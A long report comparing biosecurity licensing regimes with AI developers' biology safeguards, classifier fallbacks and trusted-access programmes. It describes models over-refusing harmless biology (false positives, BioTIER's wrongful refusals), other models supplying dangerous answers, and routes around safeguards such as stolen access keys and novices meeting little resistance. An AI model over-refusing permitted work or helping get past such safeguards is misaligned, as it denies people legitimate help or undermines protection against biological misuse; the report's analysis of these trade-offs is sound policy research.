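The programme also reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. That record covers only select agents, so it excludes Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago geneticist who died in 2009 after becoming infected with a weakened strain of the plague bacterium that he studied. The select agent rules did not apply to the strain because officials had judged it too weak to pose a severe threat.

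The number of registered institutions fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and 105 withdrew over that period. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. The figures do not show how many institutions gave up useful research because the rules were too burdensome, which would be a drawback of licensing.

Later totals will be harder to compare because the government removed several agents from the list in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). The removed agents included those most often registered with CDC, three species of *Brucella*, a genus of bacteria that spreads from livestock to people. A laboratory that held nothing else on the list no longer needs to register, so a drop in registrations could simply reflect the shorter list.

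### What other countries check

The American system focuses on a list of agents and the records of the people who handle them. The controls in Denmark, Canada, the United Kingdom and Israel each cover something that an American registration covers less fully or not at all.

Denmark licenses equipment and technology as well as microbes. Its 2008 biosecurity law covers listed biological substances, systems for delivering them and related materials that could help someone make a biological weapon. A company that wants to hold any of these needs a licence from the Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness. The company must show a legitimate purpose, assess its security weaknesses and put someone in charge of biosecurity. An American company that owned the same equipment but no select agent would not need to register with the Federal Select Agent Program.

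The Danish approach is the closest of the four to an exemption from an AI filter, because it covers both the organism and the means of making a weapon. It also shows why those means are hard to license. Much of the equipment that could help an attacker is also used to make food, medicines and vaccines, so officials have to judge the purpose as well as the equipment itself.

Canada combines a broad licence with a security clearance for a smaller group. Under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, laboratories need a licence even for many moderately dangerous microbes that the American list leaves out. Anyone who wants unsupervised access to the most sensitive agents must also obtain a clearance from the Public Health Agency of Canada. The government checks criminal records and police files and consults the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, so it can consider information that has never led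 to a charge. But an applicant may find it hard to answer an intelligence assessment that she cannot see in full.

The United Kingdom gives the central role to the police. Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 requires occupiers of premises to notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using a listed pathogen or toxin there. Police can inspect the site, demand the names of everyone with access and require better locks, alarms or procedures. The Home Secretary can bar a named person on security grounds, and that person can appeal to a special commission.

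This gives British officials more discretion than the FBI's list of grounds gives American ones. But scientists do not receive a personal licence under the counter-terrorism law. Even if the police have raised no objection to a British virologist, she may have little to show an AI company beyond her employer's word, while a Canadian virologist could show a formal clearance.

Israel's Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law of 2008 restricts listed agents to institutions that the Ministry of Health has authorized, and it also requires approval for research on those agents. An Israeli approval therefore gives more information than an American registration about what the scientist intends to do with the agent, though it still covers only listed agents.

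### The anthrax letters

None of the American checks on laboratory staff existed in the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. At the time, laboratories had to register before sending certain pathogens to one another, but not to keep them.

The FBI's investigation focused for years on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement with him worth about $5.8 million.

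By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the same institute for almost three decades and had helped the FBI examine material from the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court ever tested the evidence against him. The Department of Justice closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that he had acted alone. It relied on a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask of anthrax in his care, his unusual late hours in the laboratory before the letters were sent, and behaviour that it took as an attempt to mislead investigators.

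A National Research Council committee published *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* in 2011. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with Ivins's flask as the source, but the same genetic variants might have arisen separately in another culture, and the FBI had not done enough to rule that out. It also concluded that the Department of Justice had overstated the strength of the link to the flask.

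The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone and had drawn its conclusion from all the evidence. The committee and the FBI can both be right, because the genetic work narrowed the search, while the case against Ivins depended on circumstantial evidence that some of his colleagues and his lawyer rejected.

The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a separate group of mainly psychiatric specialists, reviewed Ivins's medical and investigative records with a court's permission. Its report, made public in March 2011, described a long history of mental illness, obsessive behaviour and undetected crimes, including burglaries, that began before the Army institute hired him. The panel concluded that this history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. Officials could have found much of it by following up on what was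 in his medical records.

The panel read Ivins's records after the government had named him as the killer, which makes warning signs easier to see. Many people have a history of mental illness, and very few of them ever attack anyone. A rule that excluded them all would remove many safe scientists and give others a reason to avoid treatment. But the criticism of the institute holds even if somebody else sent the letters, because the institute let Ivins work with anthrax for years without examining information that bore directly on his suitability.

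The FBI records check would probably not have barred Ivins from the institute's laboratories in 2001, because he had no known conviction or other record that would have made him a restricted person. He also kept his access until 2007, several years after the check became compulsory.

The Tier 1 rules, which came in after Ivins's death, address the problem more directly. An institution must now assess each person before giving them access to anthrax, and colleagues must be able to report worrying behaviour. Under these rules, someone might have raised the alarm about Ivins. But peer reporting depends on what colleagues notice and are willing to report, and Ivins was a respected scientist who seems to have told his therapists things that his managers did not know.

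### Live anthrax from licensed laboratories

An institution can also fail when all its staff are honest. The CDC laboratory that mistakenly sent out live anthrax in June 2014 was registered, and its staff had approval to handle the bacterium. The colleagues who received the samples worked in less secure laboratories without suitable protection. CDC offered antibiotics and vaccination to the dozens of people who may have been exposed, and nobody became ill.

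CDC's review in July 2014 found that the scientists had used an unproven method of killing the bacteria and that no supervisor had approved a written plan. While looking into the incident, CDC's leaders learned that the agency's influenza laboratory had sent a Department of Agriculture laboratory a sample of a mild bird flu virus that was contaminated with H5N1. Staff had known about the mistake for more than a month before senior managers heard of it.

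A much larger failure was discovered in May 2015, when a private company found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample had come from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that prepared killed anthrax for testing detection equipment. According to a later GAO review, Dugway had made 575 shipments of live anthrax between 2004 and 2015, to 194 laboratories and contractors in the United States and abroad. Again, nobody is known to have fallen ill.

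Dugway was registered throughout those years, and its staff were subject to the FBI check. Neither measure helped, because the method for killing the spores was faulty, and so were the tests that should have shown whether it had worked. An Army investigation also criticized the site's leaders for complacency.

The rules don't count a killed select agent as a select agent, so laboratories can send it to recipients who have no registration or secure rooms. This makes the consequences worse when the sender is wrong and the sample is still alive, because it leaves the licensed system and its protections. Since 2017 the government has required laboratories to use a killing procedure they have validated and to test for surviving organisms.

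The Dugway case is a useful precedent for exemptions of any kind. Dugway was licensed to hold live anthrax, but nearly two hundred recipients relied on its judgement that the samples it sent them were safe. The licence certified the laboratory's facilities, people and procedures in general, not the accuracy of each statement it made to others.

The failures also raised doubts about the inspectors. In 2017 GAO found that the Federal Select Agent Program was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run it, also operate laboratories that hold select agents. The two agencies had taken steps to reduce this conflict, such as having the Department of Agriculture lead inspections of CDC. GAO also found that the programme lacked a good way to direct inspections to the highest-risk activities.

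### Has licensing prevented misuse?

Supporters of licensing can fairly point out that no one with select agent approval is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack since the programme began in 2003. The anthrax letters came earlier, and the incidents of 2014 and 2015 were accidents. Nearly 9,000 people hold approval, and most do ordinary diagnostic or research work, so deliberate misuse is clearly very rare.

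The checks may also work in ways the statistics don't show. A person with a serious conviction may not apply because he expects the FBI to find it. An employer may reject a candidate for Tier 1 work before any federal official sees the name. Someone may lose access for a while and get help after a colleague reports a concern. The annual report counts the people whom the FBI check excludes, but not those whom institutions turn down or remove through their own suitability assessments.

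However, two decades without an attack by an approved insider is weak evidence about an event this rare. If such attacks happened at random, once every seven years on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the 21 years from 2004 to 2024. A much higher rate is therefore unlikely, but the record is consistent with one attack every ten or twenty years. Even that rate could be intolerable for a pathogen that spreads between people.

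The record also does not show how much of the safety comes from licensing. Before 2003, scientists could hold these agents without an FBI check, and attacks by laboratory insiders were already very rare. Measuring the effect would require a similar group of scientists who work without the checks, and no government is likely to create one.

The official figures also depend on institutions reporting their own problems. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University became infected with *Brucella*, and the university did not tell CDC as the law required. Officials did not discover the case through their own inspections. It became public the next year after an outside group obtained university records. CDC suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million. The penalty gave other universities a strong reason to report, but nobody knows how many similar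 cases remain hidden.

A 2026 criminal case shows how much can remain unclear even when the authorities find something. In June, federal prosecutors charged two NIH scientists from a high-containment laboratory in Montana over samples they had brought back from the Republic of Congo. According to Drew's *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with 'smuggling' virus*, prosecutors accuse them of failing to declare biological material and telling customs officers that it was diagnostic equipment. Tests on some of the 113 vials found genetic material from mpox virus, but the virus was inactivated and could not infect anyone.

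The charges are unproven, and nobody has accused the two men of planning to hurt people. A lawyer for one of them told KPAX that the purpose was research to fight the disease. NIH responded by restricting access to the affected laboratories and auditing their stocks. If the allegations are true, scientists whom a government laboratory trusted with dangerous viruses ignored the transport rules for what they saw as a good reason. An AI developer might want to know that before giving the same people an exemption, even though it would not count as an attack in any assessment of the licensing system.

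## What do AI safeguards block in biology, and what does that cost researchers?

Marta Reyes's grant and her university's registration don't affect which answers she can get from an AI model. The developer knows about neither, so its filter applies to her as it does to any other user. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 to the public with almost all biology requests blocked.

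Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked nearly everything in biology. Its tests had found that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic did not yet have a filter that could reliably separate dangerous requests from harmless ones. The broad block allowed it to release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner.

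### How a classifier and a fallback work

Anthropic uses a safeguard classifier to screen requests to Fable 5 and the model's answers. To build it, Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing which biology content to allow and which to block. It develops training examples from these rules, and the classifier learns from the examples how to sort requests it has never seen. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's classifiers also flagged requests about cybersecurity, chemistry and building advanced AI.

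Suppose Reyes asks Fable 5 to help her interpret the results of her antiviral study. The classifier flags the request as virology, and the system passes it to Opus 5, a less capable Claude model. This is called a fallback. It is better for her than a refusal because Opus 5 may still give her a useful answer. But Opus 5 is weaker at biology, and it may also refuse, because the Opus models have their own biology safeguards.

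A classifier can stop a harmless request (a false positive) or let a dangerous one through (a false negative). Unless the developer improves the classifier, reducing one kind of mistake usually means accepting more of the other. Anthropic chose to accept more false positives by adding a safety margin, so the classifier also stops requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones.

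Even an accurate classifier will stop far more honest people than attackers, because attackers are so rare. If one biology request in 100,000 came from an attacker, a classifier that wrongly stopped 0.3% of harmless requests would stop about 300 of them for every dangerous one it caught. The attacker rate is invented, but *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports the 0.3% error rate from a test of BioSafe-Guard, a small filter built on a model trained on biomedical text. BioSafe-Guard also caught 98.9% of hazardous prompts. One general-purpose filter caught only 50.9%, and another caught 84.5% but wrongly stopped 11.3% of harmless prompts.

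The paper credits the biomedical text for this advantage. However, a filter of the same size trained without that text caught 97.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from training the filter for this task. The developers also measured these results themselves, on test prompts, and real users' questions may be harder to classify.

### Fable 5 after the launch

Complaints began as soon as Fable 5 came out. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist complained that the launch version blocked questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

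These anecdotes do not show how often the problem occurred, but Anthropic agreed that false positives were common. It said it had expected them and accepted them because the misuse of biology could be catastrophic.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then created new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful requests and dual-use research. In the company's own tests, the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

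Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version in September, described the 85% more narrowly, as a drop in how often harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine triggered the safeguards. Both descriptions can be true if most of the blocked requests were of that kind, which is plausible for a model that the general public uses. But Reyes can't tell from either description how many of her own requests would get through, because fallbacks could drop by 85% overall while a virologist saw almost no change.

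Her subject was among those still blocked after the August update. Fable 5 continued to pass requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 still sent requests about life sciences research and development to the Opus models. The update therefore mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Anthropic intends to serve professional biologists through a separate programme for vetted users.

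A scientist loses more in a fallback when the blocked model is much better than its replacement. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, on designing proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, the first step in developing many kinds of drug. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory, and nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A scientist who asks Fable 5.1 for the same help gets an answer from an Opus model instead.

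The Opus models may not be far behind, though. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for a later version, lists scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 on a protein design test. Opus achieved that score with the safeguards off, so the gap could be larger for an ordinary user. On a broader test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The blocks therefore seem to reduce performance only slightly when averaged over many kinds of science, but a researcher who works entirely in a blocked field would lose much more.

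### What BioTIER found

Anthropic's figures cover only its own models. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, compared models from ten developers. BioTIER is a benchmark, or standard test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and the team sorted them into three classes:

| Class | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
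|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, except researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC: research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, including basic ones about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

A model for the general public should therefore refuse the first 398 prompts and answer the other 144. The team gave each prompt to each of 52 models ten times. Three other AI models usually judged whether the reply contained the requested information, unless the developer's own filter had blocked the request.

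The models wrongly helped far more often than they wrongly refused. The best model refused 96.4% of the 398 prompts it should have refused, and the worst refused 5.6%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. On one dangerous topic, which the researchers left unnamed for safety, most models answered every prompt, and even the four most cautious answered most of them.

Anthropic's models wrongly refused most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the dangerous and dual-use prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. These wrongful refusals were concentrated in subjects close to the boundary, where the benchmark includes basic questions about virology, biosafety and biological weapons that a virology student or a biosafety officer might well ask. Marshall and colleagues discuss several earlier Claude models but not Fable 5, so their results do not show how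 it compares.

Safeguards can improve without causing more wrongful refusals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the 398 prompts when first tested and 73.5% on 2 July 2026, while its score on harmless prompts hardly changed. Over the same period, the refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes these shifts as evidence that developers adjust their safeguards after release. A researcher who plans a project around one model may find that it refuses questions it answered a few weeks earlier.

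BioTIER measures whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was correct or would have helped an attacker. The team did not try to trick the models into answering.

SecureBio concludes that wrongful refusal of legitimate science is a minority problem for now. But the benchmark counts a refusal of any of the 149 Biomedical DURC prompts as a success, even though a verified virologist could have a good reason to ask. The better a public model scores on those prompts, the less it will help Reyes with that part of her work. A more precise classifier cannot solve this, because it still would not identify the user.

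### What the blocks protect against

The case for accepting these burdens on researchers depends on uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

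The participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five tasks, including growing human cells and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the trial left out some obstacles an attacker would face.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference could have been due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they did not finish it. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success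 less likely) to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The results make a very large effect on beginners unlikely, at least with the models of that time, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

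AI made a clearer difference in work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio.

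Four of the eight task sets also had scores from experts, who had used the internet but not AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. Novices scored about the same with and without AI on a virology design problem, the main exception to the overall pattern. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given both groups the key scientific paper, so neither had to search for it. Some models also refused to help with that problem, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

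The two studies' results are consistent if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching manual skills. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile, both of which are hard to learn from text.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the novices with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. They conclude that safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the safeguards may never have been meant to block many of the test questions. The finding does suggest that the protections of mid-2025 seldom hindered determined beginners. Anthropic introduced Fable 5's much broader blocks a year later.

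Both studies used models from 2025, and current models are considerably more capable. Anthropic says Fable 5 could provide significant uplift, but outsiders can do little to check that judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, critiques the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks from Mythos 5.1. It points out that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of those risks, although it let outside groups review a near-final version of the model for several other risks.

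### What an expert might gain

Results for beginners do not show how much AI helps experts, the people an AI developer would exempt. Most of the beginners in the laboratory trial could not complete the practical work, which a trained virologist can already do. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts would be more likely to notice such errors and ask better follow-up questions. Experts could therefore gain more than beginners from the same model, but they could also gain less because they already know much of what it would tell them.

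The trial's results are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. Participants with more biology experience did not benefit detectably more from AI when growing cells, but all the participants were novices, so their experience varied little.

Early trials that included experts found little benefit from using AI models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, lists two from 2024. OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift. Anthropic tested 30 experts and found no significant uplift. The models in those trials were much weaker than today's.

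More recent but less direct evidence suggests that experts now gain more. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model called Mythos Preview, reports that the model "saves even experts substantial time". *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes a benchmark in which every AI system tested outperformed the median expert on three kinds of computer-based biology task.

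However, a model that beats experts may not help them perform better. In the computer-based study of novices, the AI models alone often scored higher than the people using them. To measure what an exemption adds, researchers would have to compare experts using a current model with similar experts using only the restricted version.

The benefits and risks of an exemption both depend on how much experts gain from the blocked answers. If they gain little, lifting the block does little harm, but Reyes has little reason to apply. If they gain a lot, an exemption could speed up her drug research, but it could also substantially help an expert who meant harm and already had the skills and laboratory that most attackers lack.

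### Do open-weight models make the blocks pointless?

If Fable 5 refuses a request, the user can turn to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The most cautious open-weight model in BioTIER refused 47.1% of the prompts it should have refused. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability, and argues that even their strongest safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. RAND reported in 2026 that the open-weight models it tested were roughly as capable as the leading closed models and had safeguards that did not withstand deliberate tampering.

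Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, still sees value in safeguards. She argues that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker must also obtain materials, make and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Guerra wants to make every stage harder by combining safeguards on models with DNA screening, early detection and the ability to trace an attack to its source. Even if attackers can get around a safeguard, it may delay them or lead less committed ones to give up.

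If the four-month estimate is right, restricting the most capable closed model keeps its abilities out of general circulation for about four months. The delay is short, but it can recur with each new model. During that time, vetted scientists could use the stronger model to work on vaccines and detection while most attackers could not.

Guerra says that safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not, on their own, slow a sophisticated state with a biological weapons programme. Anthropic cites such state programmes when it explains why it blocks biology requests. If Guerra is right, Anthropic's safeguards will do more to stop individuals and small groups with few resources than to slow those states.

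The open-weight objection also affects how strict a developer should be about exemptions. If an attacker can already get nearly the same help from a downloaded model, exempting the wrong person adds little danger, and it is harder to justify blocking honest scientists. A mistaken exemption is more dangerous if the closed model is much better at the hardest problems. Developers would have to compare the models again after each major release, because a block that protects against a real danger may, a few months later, do little more than inconvenience researchers.

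## Which exemptions do AI developers now give to vetted biologists?

By December 2026, Marta Reyes could ask two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, for fuller answers than the public gets. OpenAI ran several biology access programmes and had published some of its contract terms. Anthropic ran one, the Life Sciences Verification Program, and had published much less about who qualifies. Google DeepMind planned to give a new British laboratory access to its models.

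The developers call these arrangements trusted access. Most of them deal with organizations, so Reyes would usually need her university's support even if she filled in the form herself.

### The first exemptions

In May 2025 Anthropic used classifiers to block help with making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company exempted some users from these classifiers where "their legitimate business needs require this". Staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organization was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

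Anthropic listed these exemptions among the routes an attacker might exploit. It expected that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, and they could get them through an exempted account. An attacker could avoid the vetting by stealing an exempted customer's access key, the code that lets software use the customer's account. Anthropic hired outside firms to watch for leaked keys on sale, particularly those of exempted organizations. Given this monitoring and its other safeguards, it considered this route unlikely.

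OpenAI's early exemption was narrower. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as highly capable in biology, and added stronger safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for people doing beneficial research. The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which can request an application from their account representative. OpenAI then considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and how it plans to use the models.

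An approved institution gets more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still refuse anything associated with weaponization "or other acute risks". OpenAI's usage policies still apply, and the company monitors the accounts for abuse. The BioTIER benchmark makes a similar division, reserving some answers for verified researchers and withholding others from everyone. OpenAI does not define an acute risk, so Reyes could not tell before applying whether the models would answer a question about how H5N1 becomes resistant to her drug.

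### Trusted Access for Biology Research

OpenAI has since opened a second route, with a public application form. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's mainline models and directs organizations that need its most capable biology models to a separate programme. OpenAI does not explain on either page how this route relates to the Special Access Program.

Someone at Reyes's university would have to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on its behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before it approves the application and at any time afterwards. The permitted uses are broad, including vaccine development, genomics, quality assurance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably covers an investor's checks on a biotechnology company.

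The contract narrows this list to the activities in each customer's approved application. If the university had applied only for antiviral research, its plant disease researchers could not use the same permission for their work. The university must also tell OpenAI about any material change to the information it submitted.

OpenAI's form also asks the customer to declare that it has:

- policies on misconduct and channels for reporting it, such as anonymous reports;
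- basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks "where appropriate";
- a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme.

The customer promises to report any suspected misuse, unauthorized access or breach of the terms within 24 hours.

These conditions resemble the suitability checks for people with access to Tier 1 agents such as anthrax. Federal inspectors verify those checks. OpenAI can demand documents and assurances, but its terms do not provide for inspections.

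The penalties are commercial. A false statement on the form is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", with no refund and no right of appeal in the terms. A customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone else brings a claim over use that broke the rules. Some public universities cannot legally make that promise, and OpenAI exempts government bodies in that position.

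### GPT-Rosalind and the biodefence programme

The separate programme gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for life sciences research and released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, scientists can use it to analyse sequencing data, compare possible drugs and plan experiments. OpenAI restricts access to this whole model, whereas the Special Access Program loosens the filter on models that everyone can use.

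In early December, OpenAI described access as "expanded" for eligible organizations doing specialized research. An organization that wants to build GPT-Rosalind into its own software must pass an eligibility review, but the programme page does not list the criteria. The page also leaves unclear whether an individual scientist who downloads Rosalind Workbench, the accompanying research software, must pass the same review.

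In May 2026, OpenAI announced two kinds of access to GPT-Rosalind in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Developers of tools against epidemics can receive free use of the model and help launching their products. Selected US government bodies and allied partners can use it for public health and biodefence.

One of the first developers was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which makes software that screens DNA orders by what each sequence would do. OpenAI also named three larger institutions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs and tests possible treatments and vaccines, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory works on enzymes, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations supports faster vaccine development.

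Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI had briefed the White House and was preparing to admit federal health agencies. About a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government process for reviewing powerful models before release. OpenAI therefore set the terms of access itself. Trusted access is the first of five parts of the plan it published the following month in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*.

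Reyes could plausibly apply as a developer. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* accepts proposals worldwide from universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and small or medium-sized companies. It covers medical countermeasures, including antiviral drugs. She would describe her team, plan, budget and the public benefit. The form also has sections on biosecurity, access controls and her organization's readiness.

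The section on responsible use and biosecurity allows two answers of up to 2,500 characters each, or roughly 800 words in total. That may be enough for a team modeling the spread of an epidemic. For a project like hers, it is very short compared with the full risk assessment NIH would require before funding the same experiments.

OpenAI also gives priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results. Wide sharing is an advantage for most public health tools, but researchers doing dual-use work may need to publish selectively. An applicant would have to explain in the biosecurity section how she would decide what to publish. Even defensive work can raise this problem. For example, OpenAI says the Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use GPT-Rosalind partly to characterize emerging biological threats.

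### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

When Anthropic restricted biology on Fable 5 in June 2026, it offered professional scientists no public way to get an exemption. In late August it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, which it was setting up with the US government. The programme gives access to Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable.

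The same announcement offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Applicants must show that they lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution, and they can then add members of their laboratory. Anthropic had thus started to verify scientists on a large scale, but only to decide who could get these subscriptions. Verified laboratory heads were still subject to the same biology filter as other Fable users, and nobody had checked the people they added for anything beyond membership in the group.

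In September Anthropic named the biology programme and explained which safeguards it lifts. Participants could use Mythos 5.1 "with safeguards designed for professional research and development activities", and every other safeguard stayed in place. A biologist in the programme would therefore get help with drug design but could not use her permission to write software exploits. In May 2025 Anthropic had removed its classifiers for exempted users, whereas the newer programme gives them a different set of safeguards, which is safer if an account is stolen. But Anthropic has not published the rules for this set, so Reyes cannot tell which virology questions it allows.

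At first, only US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more American and foreign partners. The software vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) described the biology programme that month as invite-only. Other organizations could leave their details through Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* and wait to hear whether they might be eligible.

By mid-November life scientists could apply directly, and the programme had moved to a newer model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not state whether foreign applicants were now eligible. Its statements about individuals were also inconsistent. In September it had offered Mythos to "vetted individuals and organizations", but the November page invited researchers to apply while describing access as going to vetted organizations. A scientist without an employer might therefore be able to apply but not be eligible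 for access.

The government's role in the programme is also unclear. Anthropic said that it enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government", which could mean that officials helped choose the applicants or only that they agreed to the general design. The government has been able to interrupt access, so a scientist who relied on a Mythos model could lose it through no fault of her own. Anthropic made an earlier model, Mythos 5, unavailable for a time in 2026 and restored it to a set of US organizations after the government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

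### What Anthropic records

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days for safety monitoring. Drug companies may object, since a prompt can contain an unpublished compound or a patient's data. Some customers of the parallel cybersecurity programme can keep an existing agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing, but the November page lists no such exception for biologists.

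Thirty days is a short time to keep conversations, given that the threat Anthropic described in 2025 involves someone seeking help over weeks or months. A reviewer who became suspicious in the third month could no longer read the first questions, unless the company keeps flagged conversations longer. Automated monitoring may detect a problem sooner, but a project that changes slowly from its approved purpose to a dangerous one is easier to recognize from its full history.

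Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Software still checks them for misuse, but if a flagged exchange needs human review, the customer does it by default. This protects trade secrets, and a university can judge better than an AI company whether a question belongs to an approved experiment. However, it also means that an institution reviews its own staff. The review would probably work against a rogue student, but would be much weaker if the person responsible for it were misusing the model.

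### Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Google DeepMind's plan is tied to the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the United Kingdom announced in autumn 2026. The lab is meant to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times, it has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is part of a £165 million national programme on AI and biosecurity.

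Hindustan Times reports that Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and will "look to provide" trusted access to its leading Gemini models and specialized science models. That wording describes an intention, and the newspaper gives no start date. It also does not report whether access would be limited to the lab's own staff or extend to outside scientists who work with it.

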